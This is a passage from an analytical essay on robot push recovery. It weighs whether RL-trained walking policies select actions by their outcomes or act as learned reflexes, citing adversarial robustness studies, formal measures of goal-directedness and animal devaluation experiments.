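In these recoveries, the policy may be selecting whichever learned skill leads back to the commanded outcome. Nobody specified the order of the steps, they differed with the direction of the push, and the robot ended up standing, as commanded. The training reward is consistent with this interpretation because, after the first stage, Li and colleagues weighted task completion more heavily than copying the reference motion. Leaving the standing pose for a few steps would therefore increase the total reward if it prevented a fall.

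Training on varied commands could also explain the recoveries, if the new pushes put the robot in states that those commands had already produced. When a simulated Cassie walking at 1 m/s gets the command to stand still, it has 31 N·s of forward momentum to absorb, as it might after a shove, so it must take a few steps before it can stand. Li and colleagues trained the policy on these transitions, and their reference walks covered speeds of up to 1 m/s forward or backward and 0.3 m/s sideways. The backward hop has a similar precedent, because the jumping policy had practised jumping backward.

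Li and colleagues explain their results similarly. They argue that a policy works best while the robot's motion stays within the range covered in training, and that dynamics randomization widens that range modestly around a single task, while varied tasks widen it much more. They illustrate this with a conceptual diagram but do not measure how far the ranges overlap.

The sideways pull is awkward for the skill-selection reading, because the versatile policy didn't restore the commanded outcome. It kept the robot up but let it drift. Simple feedback can produce the same behavior. In the one-dimensional balancing problem, suppose a constant push d is added to the lean at every step. The lean then settles at

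x = d / (k − 0.2)

which is about 1.7d for the best gain of 0.7935. The body stays up with a constant lean, although the gain was worked out for disturbances that average zero. RL and noise-injected cloning both arrive at this gain, so survival under a constant push wouldn't show which of them had trained the policy.

A constant force also changes how the body responds to each action, so the right action may differ even in a familiar posture. Cassie's policy could partly compensate for this because its two-second history contains evidence of the force. When Li and colleagues pulled a simulated runner backward with 40 N for three seconds, the internal values that the policy computed from that history changed during the pull.

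### How to measure the overlap

To decide between these readings, researchers would need to record the policy's inputs during training and again after the test push. Each record should include the body's tilt and velocity, the joint angles and speeds, the command and the recent history, because the same posture can call for different actions under different commands. The distance from a test state s to the training data could then be

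D(s) = min over training states t of ‖(s − t) / σ‖

where σ scales each variable by its spread in training. Fresh training episodes would supply a baseline. If 95 percent of their states had a D below 0.5, for example, then a push that kept the robot below 0.5 would have produced no new states by this measure.

If the exposure view is right, recovery should become rarer as the distance D rises. Frequent recovery at distances well above the baseline would count against the simple form of this view. A comparison with imitation learning would require testing an imitation policy, trained on the same states, with the same pushes.

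A more direct experiment would train a policy only to stand, but start each episode from a state recorded during versatile training. If the policy learned to step after a push, exposure to those states would be enough without practice at other tasks. If it still fell, the other tasks would have to contribute something more. Training a student only on expert labels in those states would then test whether that stage of training needed a reward.

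### Falls that no policy could prevent

A policy's failure just outside its training range supports the exposure view only if an optimal policy would have survived. In the balancing problem with the correction limited to 1, no policy can stop a lean above 5 from growing. If training included leans of up to 4.9 and the body falls from 5.1, the limit on the correction explains the fall. Training is a plausible cause if it included leans only up to 2 and the body falls from 2.5, because full corrections would have reduced the lean to 2.0, then 1.4, then 0.68.

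Nobody knows the optimal policy for a real robot, but if one controller survives a disturbance, survival was possible on that robot. Of Cassie's three running policies, the versatile policy withstood a 30 N push that the other two could not, so the robot was physically capable of surviving it.

*Evaluating Robots Like Human Infants* (2025) describes a less clear case on Cassie. With a blind controller trained on flat ground, the robot sped up on steeper downhill slopes and failed beyond about 30 percent of the study's difficulty scale. Controllers with an added visual component, trained on varied terrain, learned to brake and managed steeper slopes. The robot was therefore physically capable of handling those slopes, but the improvement could have come from vision, the training terrain, or both.

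### Attacks that search for a fall

Random pushes may miss the disturbances that a robot handles worst. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for these disturbances by training a second network, the adversary, to make a walking robot fall. At every step, the adversary receives the robot's state and outputs a disturbance within fixed limits. It trains with PPO and receives a penalty for each step the robot stays up, with smaller rewards for tilting the trunk, shaking it or overloading the motors. Another term keeps the disturbance smooth, because real sensor errors rarely flip between extremes.

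The adversary's first target was a simple ANYmal policy, trained with Rudin and colleagues' code and without random forces. The simulated robot walked at 0.4 m/s while horizontal forces of up to 100 N on each axis acted on its trunk. Four ordinary push tests, with constant forces, changing forces or 0.2-second shoves, caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the adversary made the robot fall every time.

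Shi and colleagues also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the robot, using joysticks that controlled forces and commands. Only three succeeded, with average times to a fall ranging from 4.0 to 11.5 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for an adversary limited to five changes per second.

Training with random forces reduced this weakness but didn't remove it. Shi and colleagues trained another policy with forces of up to 100 N that changed five times a second. It withstood stronger attacks than a policy trained without random forces, but an adversary limited to 100 N could still make it fall. The adversary could match each force to the robot's motion, which random forces would rarely do. Its forces were within the training range but probably led to new states, whereas the new disturbance to Cassie may have led to familiar ones. Shi and colleagues didn't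 measure the overlap with training states either.

The second target was a much stronger ANYmal policy by Miki and colleagues, which had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. The adversary could send false commands of up to 0.5 m/s and 0.5 rad/s, add errors of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its orientation, and apply forces of up to 15 N to its feet. The simulated robot withstood each of these attacks alone but fell under any two together.

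On the real robot, Shi and colleagues used only the false commands and orientation errors. The robot lost its balance on flat ground with errors of up to 3 degrees but withstood errors of up to 2 degrees, as in simulation. Ordinary orientation errors on flat indoor ground reached almost 3 degrees, so the attack used errors of a realistic size, though it timed them deliberately.

An attack of the same kind also toppled a simulated Unitree A1 controlled by MPC. That controller had no training data, so a fall under attack is not by itself evidence that a controller was trained on too few disturbances.

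### Retraining on the attacks

Shi and colleagues then trained the policies further under attack, without changing the reward. For the Miki policy, they replaced the random disturbances with the adversary's 5 percent of the time. New adversaries could no longer topple the robot in simulation or in the real world, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The policy's average error in following commands changed by less than 0.01 m/s on each of four terrains. The policy also kept the robot upright during pushes on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the robot had quickly lost its balance under the original policy. The improvement suggests that the robot was physically capable of surviving the earlier attacks.

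Another experiment gives stronger support to the exposure view. Shi and colleagues trained the simple policy with forces within 45 degrees of straight ahead or straight back. As expected, it was vulnerable to sideways pushes, and the first adversary toppled it towards one side. Further training against that adversary helped on that side but left the robot vulnerable on the other, where a second adversary toppled it. After training against the second adversary, the policy resisted pushes from both sides better.

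The experiment changed only the states in which the policy practised, not the reward. The policy didn't fully transfer its correction from one side to the other, although the robot's body is nearly symmetrical. So the reward was not enough without practice in the right states. But PPO found the corrections, so the experiment doesn't show whether expert labels in those states would have worked as well.

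A weakness may remain even when a new attack fails. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee finding every weakness, and each adversary tends to settle on a single strategy.

Newer studies extend these attacks. *Keep on Going* (2025) concentrates errors in a humanoid's sensor readings and motor commands on a few critical moments, because most of an attack spread evenly over time is wasted while the robot is stable. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks PPO policies for two simulated quadrupeds, ANYmal and Aliengo. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), training against an adversary raised a biped's average time to fall under a constant force from 8.48 to 9.71, about 15 percent. The training also made the biped's response more even across directions.

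Some policies cope with forces beyond their training range. *ADAPT* (2026) describes a humanoid policy that receives an estimate of the external force on the robot. The policy trained with forces of up to 40 N and adjusted the robot's posture to resist 60 N, though this may have required only a stronger version of its response to 40 N.

### PA-LOCO and the value of sensing a push

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PA-LOCO*, also trained a policy to infer outside forces, but on a Unitree Go1 quadruped with no force sensors. They used teacher–student training, in which the teacher's privileged information included the simulated forces and a separate encoder network compressed each kind of information. The student worked from one second of sensor readings. They then froze the student and used RL to train a small network that corrected its actions. Training included horizontal forces that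 grew stronger as the robot improved, up to 60 N on each axis.

Xiao and colleagues tested the real robot by swinging a water bottle on a 2.65 m pendulum into its side as it walked at 1 m/s. They estimate that the impact changed the robot's sideways velocity by about 1.3 m/s with a 2.2 kg bottle and 2 m/s with a 4.6 kg bottle.

| Policy | Stayed up, 2.2 kg | Stayed up, 4.6 kg | Sideways shift, 4.6 kg | Recovery time, 4.6 kg |
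|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization only | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 1.46 m | 1.98 s |
| Student with separate encoders | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.64 m | 0.89 s |
| Student with extra RL stage | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.59 m | 0.75 s |

A version that compressed all the information in a single encoder walked too unsteadily on the real robot to take the test.

It's unclear whether these impacts were outside the training range, because Xiao and colleagues don't report how long the training forces lasted. A 60 N force would have to act for 0.4 s to change the velocity of a 12 kg robot by 2 m/s. The policy in the table's first row also trained with randomization, which they describe as including random forces. Its worse results may therefore be due more to what it could infer about a push than to how many pushes it trained on.

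The samples are small. A gap at least as large as the one between 3 of 7 and 9 of 10 would occur by chance about one time in ten, although the shorter shifts and recovery times also suggest a real difference. The extra RL stage prevented only one more fall in ten, which is too few to show that the student needed a reward.

When Xiao and colleagues kicked the robot from the front, it lowered its trunk from about 0.29 to 0.22 m and put its feet down more often. The reward penalizes deviations from a target trunk height. If that target is close to 0.29 m, the penalty for crouching is about 5 × 0.07² ≈ 0.025 per step, compared with a reward of 1 for perfectly tracking the commanded speed. The benefit of preventing a fall easily outweighs that penalty. The randomization-only policy showed no average drop in trunk height after the pendulum impacts, although it was also trained with RL.

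## What recovery shows about the pursuit of outcomes

When Xiao and colleagues kicked the Go1, it lowered its trunk and stayed on its feet. An observer might say it crouched to avoid falling, which could mean any of three things.

- Training claim: a reward for outcomes, such as staying upright, shaped the policy.
- Description claim: people can predict the robot's behavior well by assuming that it serves an outcome.
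- Selection claim: the policy represents an outcome and uses it to select actions.

The balancing problem shows that one of these claims can be true of a policy while another is false. Its best policy, u = −0.7935x, multiplies the lean x by a constant. RL, the Riccati equation and regression on an expert's labels all produce that constant, so whether the training claim is true depends on which method was used. The description claim is true in every case because the policy minimizes the average of x² + u², but the selection claim is false because the constant stays the same even if the designer now wants a different outcome.

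The description claim is also easy to satisfy here. Every gain between 0.37 and 1.2 is optimal for some relative weighting of leaning and effort, so even a poor copy of the expert is optimal for some weighting.

### Why a good clone recovers like its teacher

Training affects how a robot recovers from a push only through the joint targets that its policy returns. If a cloned policy and its RL-trained teacher return the same targets for the same inputs, push tests cannot be used to tell which of them was trained with a reward.

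Real clones are only approximately equal to their teachers. Suppose the clone's commands never differ from the teacher's by more than δ, and the robot is stable under the teacher's control in the sense used in the theory of noise injection, with constants C and ρ. Adding up the effects of all the differences shows that the two runs never drift further apart than

Cδ / (1 − ρ)

With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, that is 10δ. A gap of this size could still make the robot fall when the push is close to the largest the teacher can survive, but it would hardly matter for weaker pushes.

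Judging by the success rates of Carroll and colleagues' humanoid students, recovery can rule out a bad copy of a teacher policy but does little to distinguish a good copy from the teacher. Suppose an unlabeled policy is equally likely to be the student trained with pushes (98.2 percent) or a teacher that never falls. If it survives ten trials, the probability that it is the teacher rises only to about 55 percent. If the alternative were the student trained on clean recordings (24.7 percent), ten survivals would favor the teacher by more than a million to one.

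### States that neither policy trained on

A single clone that falls where its teacher stays standing is weak evidence about reward. Defenders of the outcome view can reply that the two policies may agree in every training state and still differ elsewhere, as neural networks often do. But two networks trained in the same way from different random starting weights can also differ outside their training data. Even the Laikago policies trained with the same reward and settings sometimes withstood quite different pushes.

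A fair test would be to train several RL policies and several clones, then check whether the two groups differ more from each other than the policies within each group do. An adversary like the one Shi and colleagues built could be rewarded for finding pushes that make the clone fall but not its teacher, and a second adversary for finding the opposite. If the first kind of push were much more common across many teacher-clone pairs, RL would have made a detectable difference to how the policies behave.

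There is some reason to expect policies trained with RL to behave differently from clones trained to copy them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RL agents placed in unfamiliar situations had coherent preferences. They tended to pursue objects that shared particular features with their training goal, even after a second stage of training on a different goal. A clone might inherit such preferences, though, if its labels showed clearly enough which features the teacher responded to. In tests of copied policies on unfamiliar motions, one student matched its teacher and another did worse.

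So the reply limits the equivalence argument to states where the policies agree, but it doesn't make recovery in ordinary push tests any more informative.

### Formal definitions of goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when this helps us predict its behavior. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea into a calculation. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent description names a function that the system optimizes. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

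P(agent | behavior) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the probability that descriptions of that kind assign to the observed actions, averaged over all the candidates.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four balloons. The candidate goals were the balloons, and the candidate devices reacted only to the cell ahead and the last move. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds favored the agent description by about 940 to 1. When it ran in circles, they favored the device description by hundreds of millions to one.

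For a walking policy, a researcher would need a list of candidate goals, such as following the commanded velocity without falling, and a near-optimal controller for each. The researcher would compare these with a set of reactive descriptions, weighted by simplicity. The balancing policy would be a close call, as a thermostat is for Orseau and colleagues, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. A network with thousands of weights would more easily count as an agent, because its goal can be stated much more briefly than its weights.

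That still wouldn't support the selection claim. Orseau and colleagues point out that it can be natural to describe an entirely reactive system in terms of goals. Their example is AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without searching ahead. A clone and a teacher that move identically would also get identical scores.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* to judging systems only by what they actually do. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse usually finds cheese on the right. If experimenters move most of the cheese to the left and the mouse learns of the change, it starts going left.

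An equivalent test for a robot would reverse the direction of a motor. In the balancing problem, reversing the correction gives

next x = (1.2 + 0.7935)x

and the lean nearly doubles at every step. The frozen policy fails whether it came from RL or cloning. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a frozen RL policy is generally not an agent but that the RL training process is, because retraining with the reversed motor would produce a different policy. Cloning a fixed expert would not, since the expert's labels would stay the same. Their definition thus separates RL from cloning, but only if researchers rerun the training. Pushing the finished robot can't reveal the difference.

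A humanoid robot adapted to a payload through a search outside its policy. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one policy for the Unitree G1 that takes a prompt, a list of numbers specifying a pose, a motion or a reward. When they attached 4 kg to the robot's torso and prompted it to stand on one leg, it lost its balance within 5 seconds. A search in simulation then found a better prompt, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds with the network's weights unchanged.

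This boundary is less clear for policies with memory. If training had included reversed motors, a policy with two seconds of history might detect the reversal and change its corrections without retraining.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to observed behavior but give it a graded score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a candidate outcome, they construct a family of policies that range from random to optimal. Each is as random as its level of success allows, and a number β sets that level. The score measures how much better the best-fitting member of the family predicts the system's actions than random guessing does:

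MEG = max over β of E[ Σ log( π_β(action | state) × number of actions ) ]

A mouse that picks the side with the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69.

If each of a quadruped's twelve joint targets had ten possible settings, the maximum score would be 12 × ln 10 ≈ 27.6 per time step. Calculating the actual score would require solving the walking problem at many levels of skill. MacDermott and colleagues warn that this may be intractable in high-dimensional settings, and their experiments used a 4-by-10 grid. There, the score for the intended goal fell as the goal became easier to reach. By the same reasoning, surviving a light shove is weak evidence that a policy is directed at keeping balance, because many policies would survive it.

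MEG also covers only the situations the system enters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early action sends them to different states. A teacher and a close clone could therefore score differently for a reason unrelated to reward. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that intervening on the system might distinguish its true goals from others that merely fit its usual behavior.

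Researchers have also looked inside the network. *SleepWalking* (2026) reports that simple linear decoders could recover information about the robot's body and the terrain from layers near the output of a frozen walking policy. Both a reflex and a plan need this information about the robot's present situation, so its presence doesn't show which one the policy uses. In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) set the internal memory of RL walking networks to zero. Fragile controllers kept walking, which suggests that they relied more on current sensor readings. This helps explain how robust controllers differ from fragile ones, but a memory of recent motion needn't represent an outcome.

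*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes both MEG and the search for goals inside networks, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if that is right, researchers can still ask the narrower question of whether the policy acts differently when the specified outcome changes.

### Outcome devaluation in animals

Animal psychologists have a standard test for whether an animal is pursuing an outcome. A rat may press a lever because it expects food or because the sight of the lever triggers a habit, and the pressing can look the same. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson separated the two explanations in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then made one group ill when they ate the pellets. A comparison group received the pellets and the illness at separate times.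 When the lever no longer delivered anything, the rats that associated the pellets with illness pressed it less. The test has to withhold the pellets because the rats could otherwise learn during it that pressing now led to something unpleasant.

*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a version in which each mouse is compared with itself. The mice drank their fill of either the flavor they had worked for or another one, and then could press the lever. Those with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavor they had worked for than after the other.

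According to the review *Predictive representations* (2024), animals tend to stop working for a devalued outcome after moderate training but often continue after extensive training. Both groups were trained with reward, so the training claim is true of both, but only the animals that stop provide evidence for the selection claim.

The same review describes a theory that equates goal-directed control with model-based RL and habit with model-free RL. PPO is model-free, so on that theory a walking policy trained with it is closer to a habit, even though its training rewarded outcomes. The comparison is loose, and *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) mentions newer accounts that attribute habits to repetition instead.

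An animal can fail a devaluation test even when its action isn't a habit. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, taught thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, for sucrose. Immediately afterwards, some rats received an injection that made them ill. Others received it six hours later. The next day, the first group performed the final action less often than the second, but the earlier action just as often. In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sucrose again after the illness also performed the earlier action less often. The sucrose's value therefore affected the earlier action, but only once the rats had experienced the change. A robot test must likewise supply the new outcome in a form that the controller can use.

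### The same push with a different outcome

An ordinary walking policy has no input for a new outcome. Its reward exists only in the training code, so editing the reward after training doesn't change how the policy behaves. In the balancing problem, suppose the penalty on effort becomes ten times as large just as a shove leaves the body with a lean of 1. The best correction then shrinks from 0.79 to 0.49.

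| Controller | Learned from a reward | Correction after the cost changes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen RL policy | Yes | 0.79 |
| Clone of that policy | No | 0.79 |
| MPC with a long horizon, given the new cost | No | 0.49 |
| RL policy with the cost of effort as an input | Yes | About 0.49, if training covered that cost |

MPC passes this test without training, while the frozen RL policy fails even though it was trained with a reward. So neither the training claim nor the selection claim implies the other.

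The policy of Li and colleagues makes a similar test possible on a humanoid, because it can receive a new outcome without retraining. During training, one network learns a code B(s) for each state, and another learns to predict which states an action will lead to under a given prompt. To convert a new reward r into a prompt, the method averages over N stored states:

z = (1/N) Σ r(sᵢ) B(sᵢ)

For a target pose, the prompt is the code of that pose. A devaluation test in simulation could then run as follows.

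1. Let the robot stand under a prompt that rewards an upright posture, and save its complete state.
2. Push it, and record its joint targets and footsteps for the next second.
3. Restore the saved state and repeat the same push, but switch at that instant to a prompt that rewards a low pelvis.
4. Repeat both runs without the push, to measure how much the new prompt changes the movement by itself.

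Switching the prompt earlier would confound the comparison, because the robot would already be crouching when pushed, and a crouching robot responds differently for mechanical reasons.

If the policy selects actions by the outcome, the robot should absorb the push as it crouches. If it takes its usual steps, stands up straight and only then crouches, the recovery didn't depend on the new outcome. The experimenters would have to choose a push mild enough to allow a direct crouch, because after a very hard push both outcomes may require the same first step. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) calls a policy consistent if it reaches a goal better when aiming for that goal than when aiming for another. The experimenters could adapt this idea by subtracting the rate of direct crouches under the standing prompt from the rate under the crouching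 prompt, so that a policy that ignored the prompt would score zero.

In tests on the real robot, Li and colleagues instead kept the outcome fixed and varied the disturbance. They prompted the robot to hold a T-pose, with its arms stretched out to the sides. After a hard shove, it drew in its arms, took several quick steps, slowed down and spread its arms again. After someone dragged it to the ground, it stood up and returned to the pose. The robot reached the same outcome through very different movements, which is good evidence for the description claim. The tests don't address the selection claim, because the desired outcome stayed the same.

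*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a frozen controller for a wheeled robot in a U-shaped maze. The controller receives a direction computed from the robot's goal. The robot succeeded in 45.8 percent of tests with the correct direction and 0.2 percent with the direction reversed, so the controller clearly used this input to choose its actions. But the direction specifies how to move next, and the controller can follow it without representing where the robot will end up.

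### Learned responses to commands

A policy can also pass a devaluation test by learning a separate response to each command. In *AMOR*, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) trained a robotic character with a policy that takes the weights of seven reward terms as input. Each training episode used a new random set of weights, so an operator can change the weights later without retraining. In the balancing problem, such a policy could store a gain of 0.79 for the ordinary penalty on effort and 0.49 for a penalty ten times as large.

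Testing an effort penalty absent from training is a weak test, because interpolating between stored responses can work nearly as well as finding the best one. If the penalty is three times as large, the best gain is 0.62, and interpolating between the two stored gains on a logarithmic scale gives 0.65, which is almost as good. A more demanding test would withhold a combination of conditions from training. The humanoid could be pushed while standing and prompted to crouch while undisturbed, but never pushed while changing to a crouch. If it then went directly into a crouch after such a push, that would be harder to explain as a stored response, though the network might still be blending two familiar movements.

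Passing wouldn't establish the training claim either, because a clone that copied the teacher's responses to every relevant combination of state and prompt would also pass.

### Persistent correction and learned reflexes

People who think outcome training favors persistent correction can argue that if a robot's first recovery step fails, a good second step still saves most of its future reward, so RL reinforces that step too. Li and colleagues similarly credit their humanoid's recoveries while following recorded motions mainly to the RL method and a reward for human-like movement, and only partly to disturbances in training. The Cassie policy that stepped after a push and then returned to standing also fits this view.

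If correction is a learned reflex, persistence has a simpler explanation. The balancing policy responds to each new lean with another correction until the lean is gone, without storing a goal or tracking its progress. A walking network could do the same with a more complicated response that includes a second step whenever the first leaves the robot tilted. Outcome training also does not guarantee persistence, since Miller and colleagues' policy took no recovery steps.

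Both views can be right about the same robot, since a reward may be an effective way to train persistent reflexes. They make different predictions only if the outcome view includes the claim that the policy selects actions by their outcomes. When a familiar push has an unfamiliar outcome, such a policy should change its recovery at once, while a set of reflexes should produce the old recovery or a blend of responses it has already learned.
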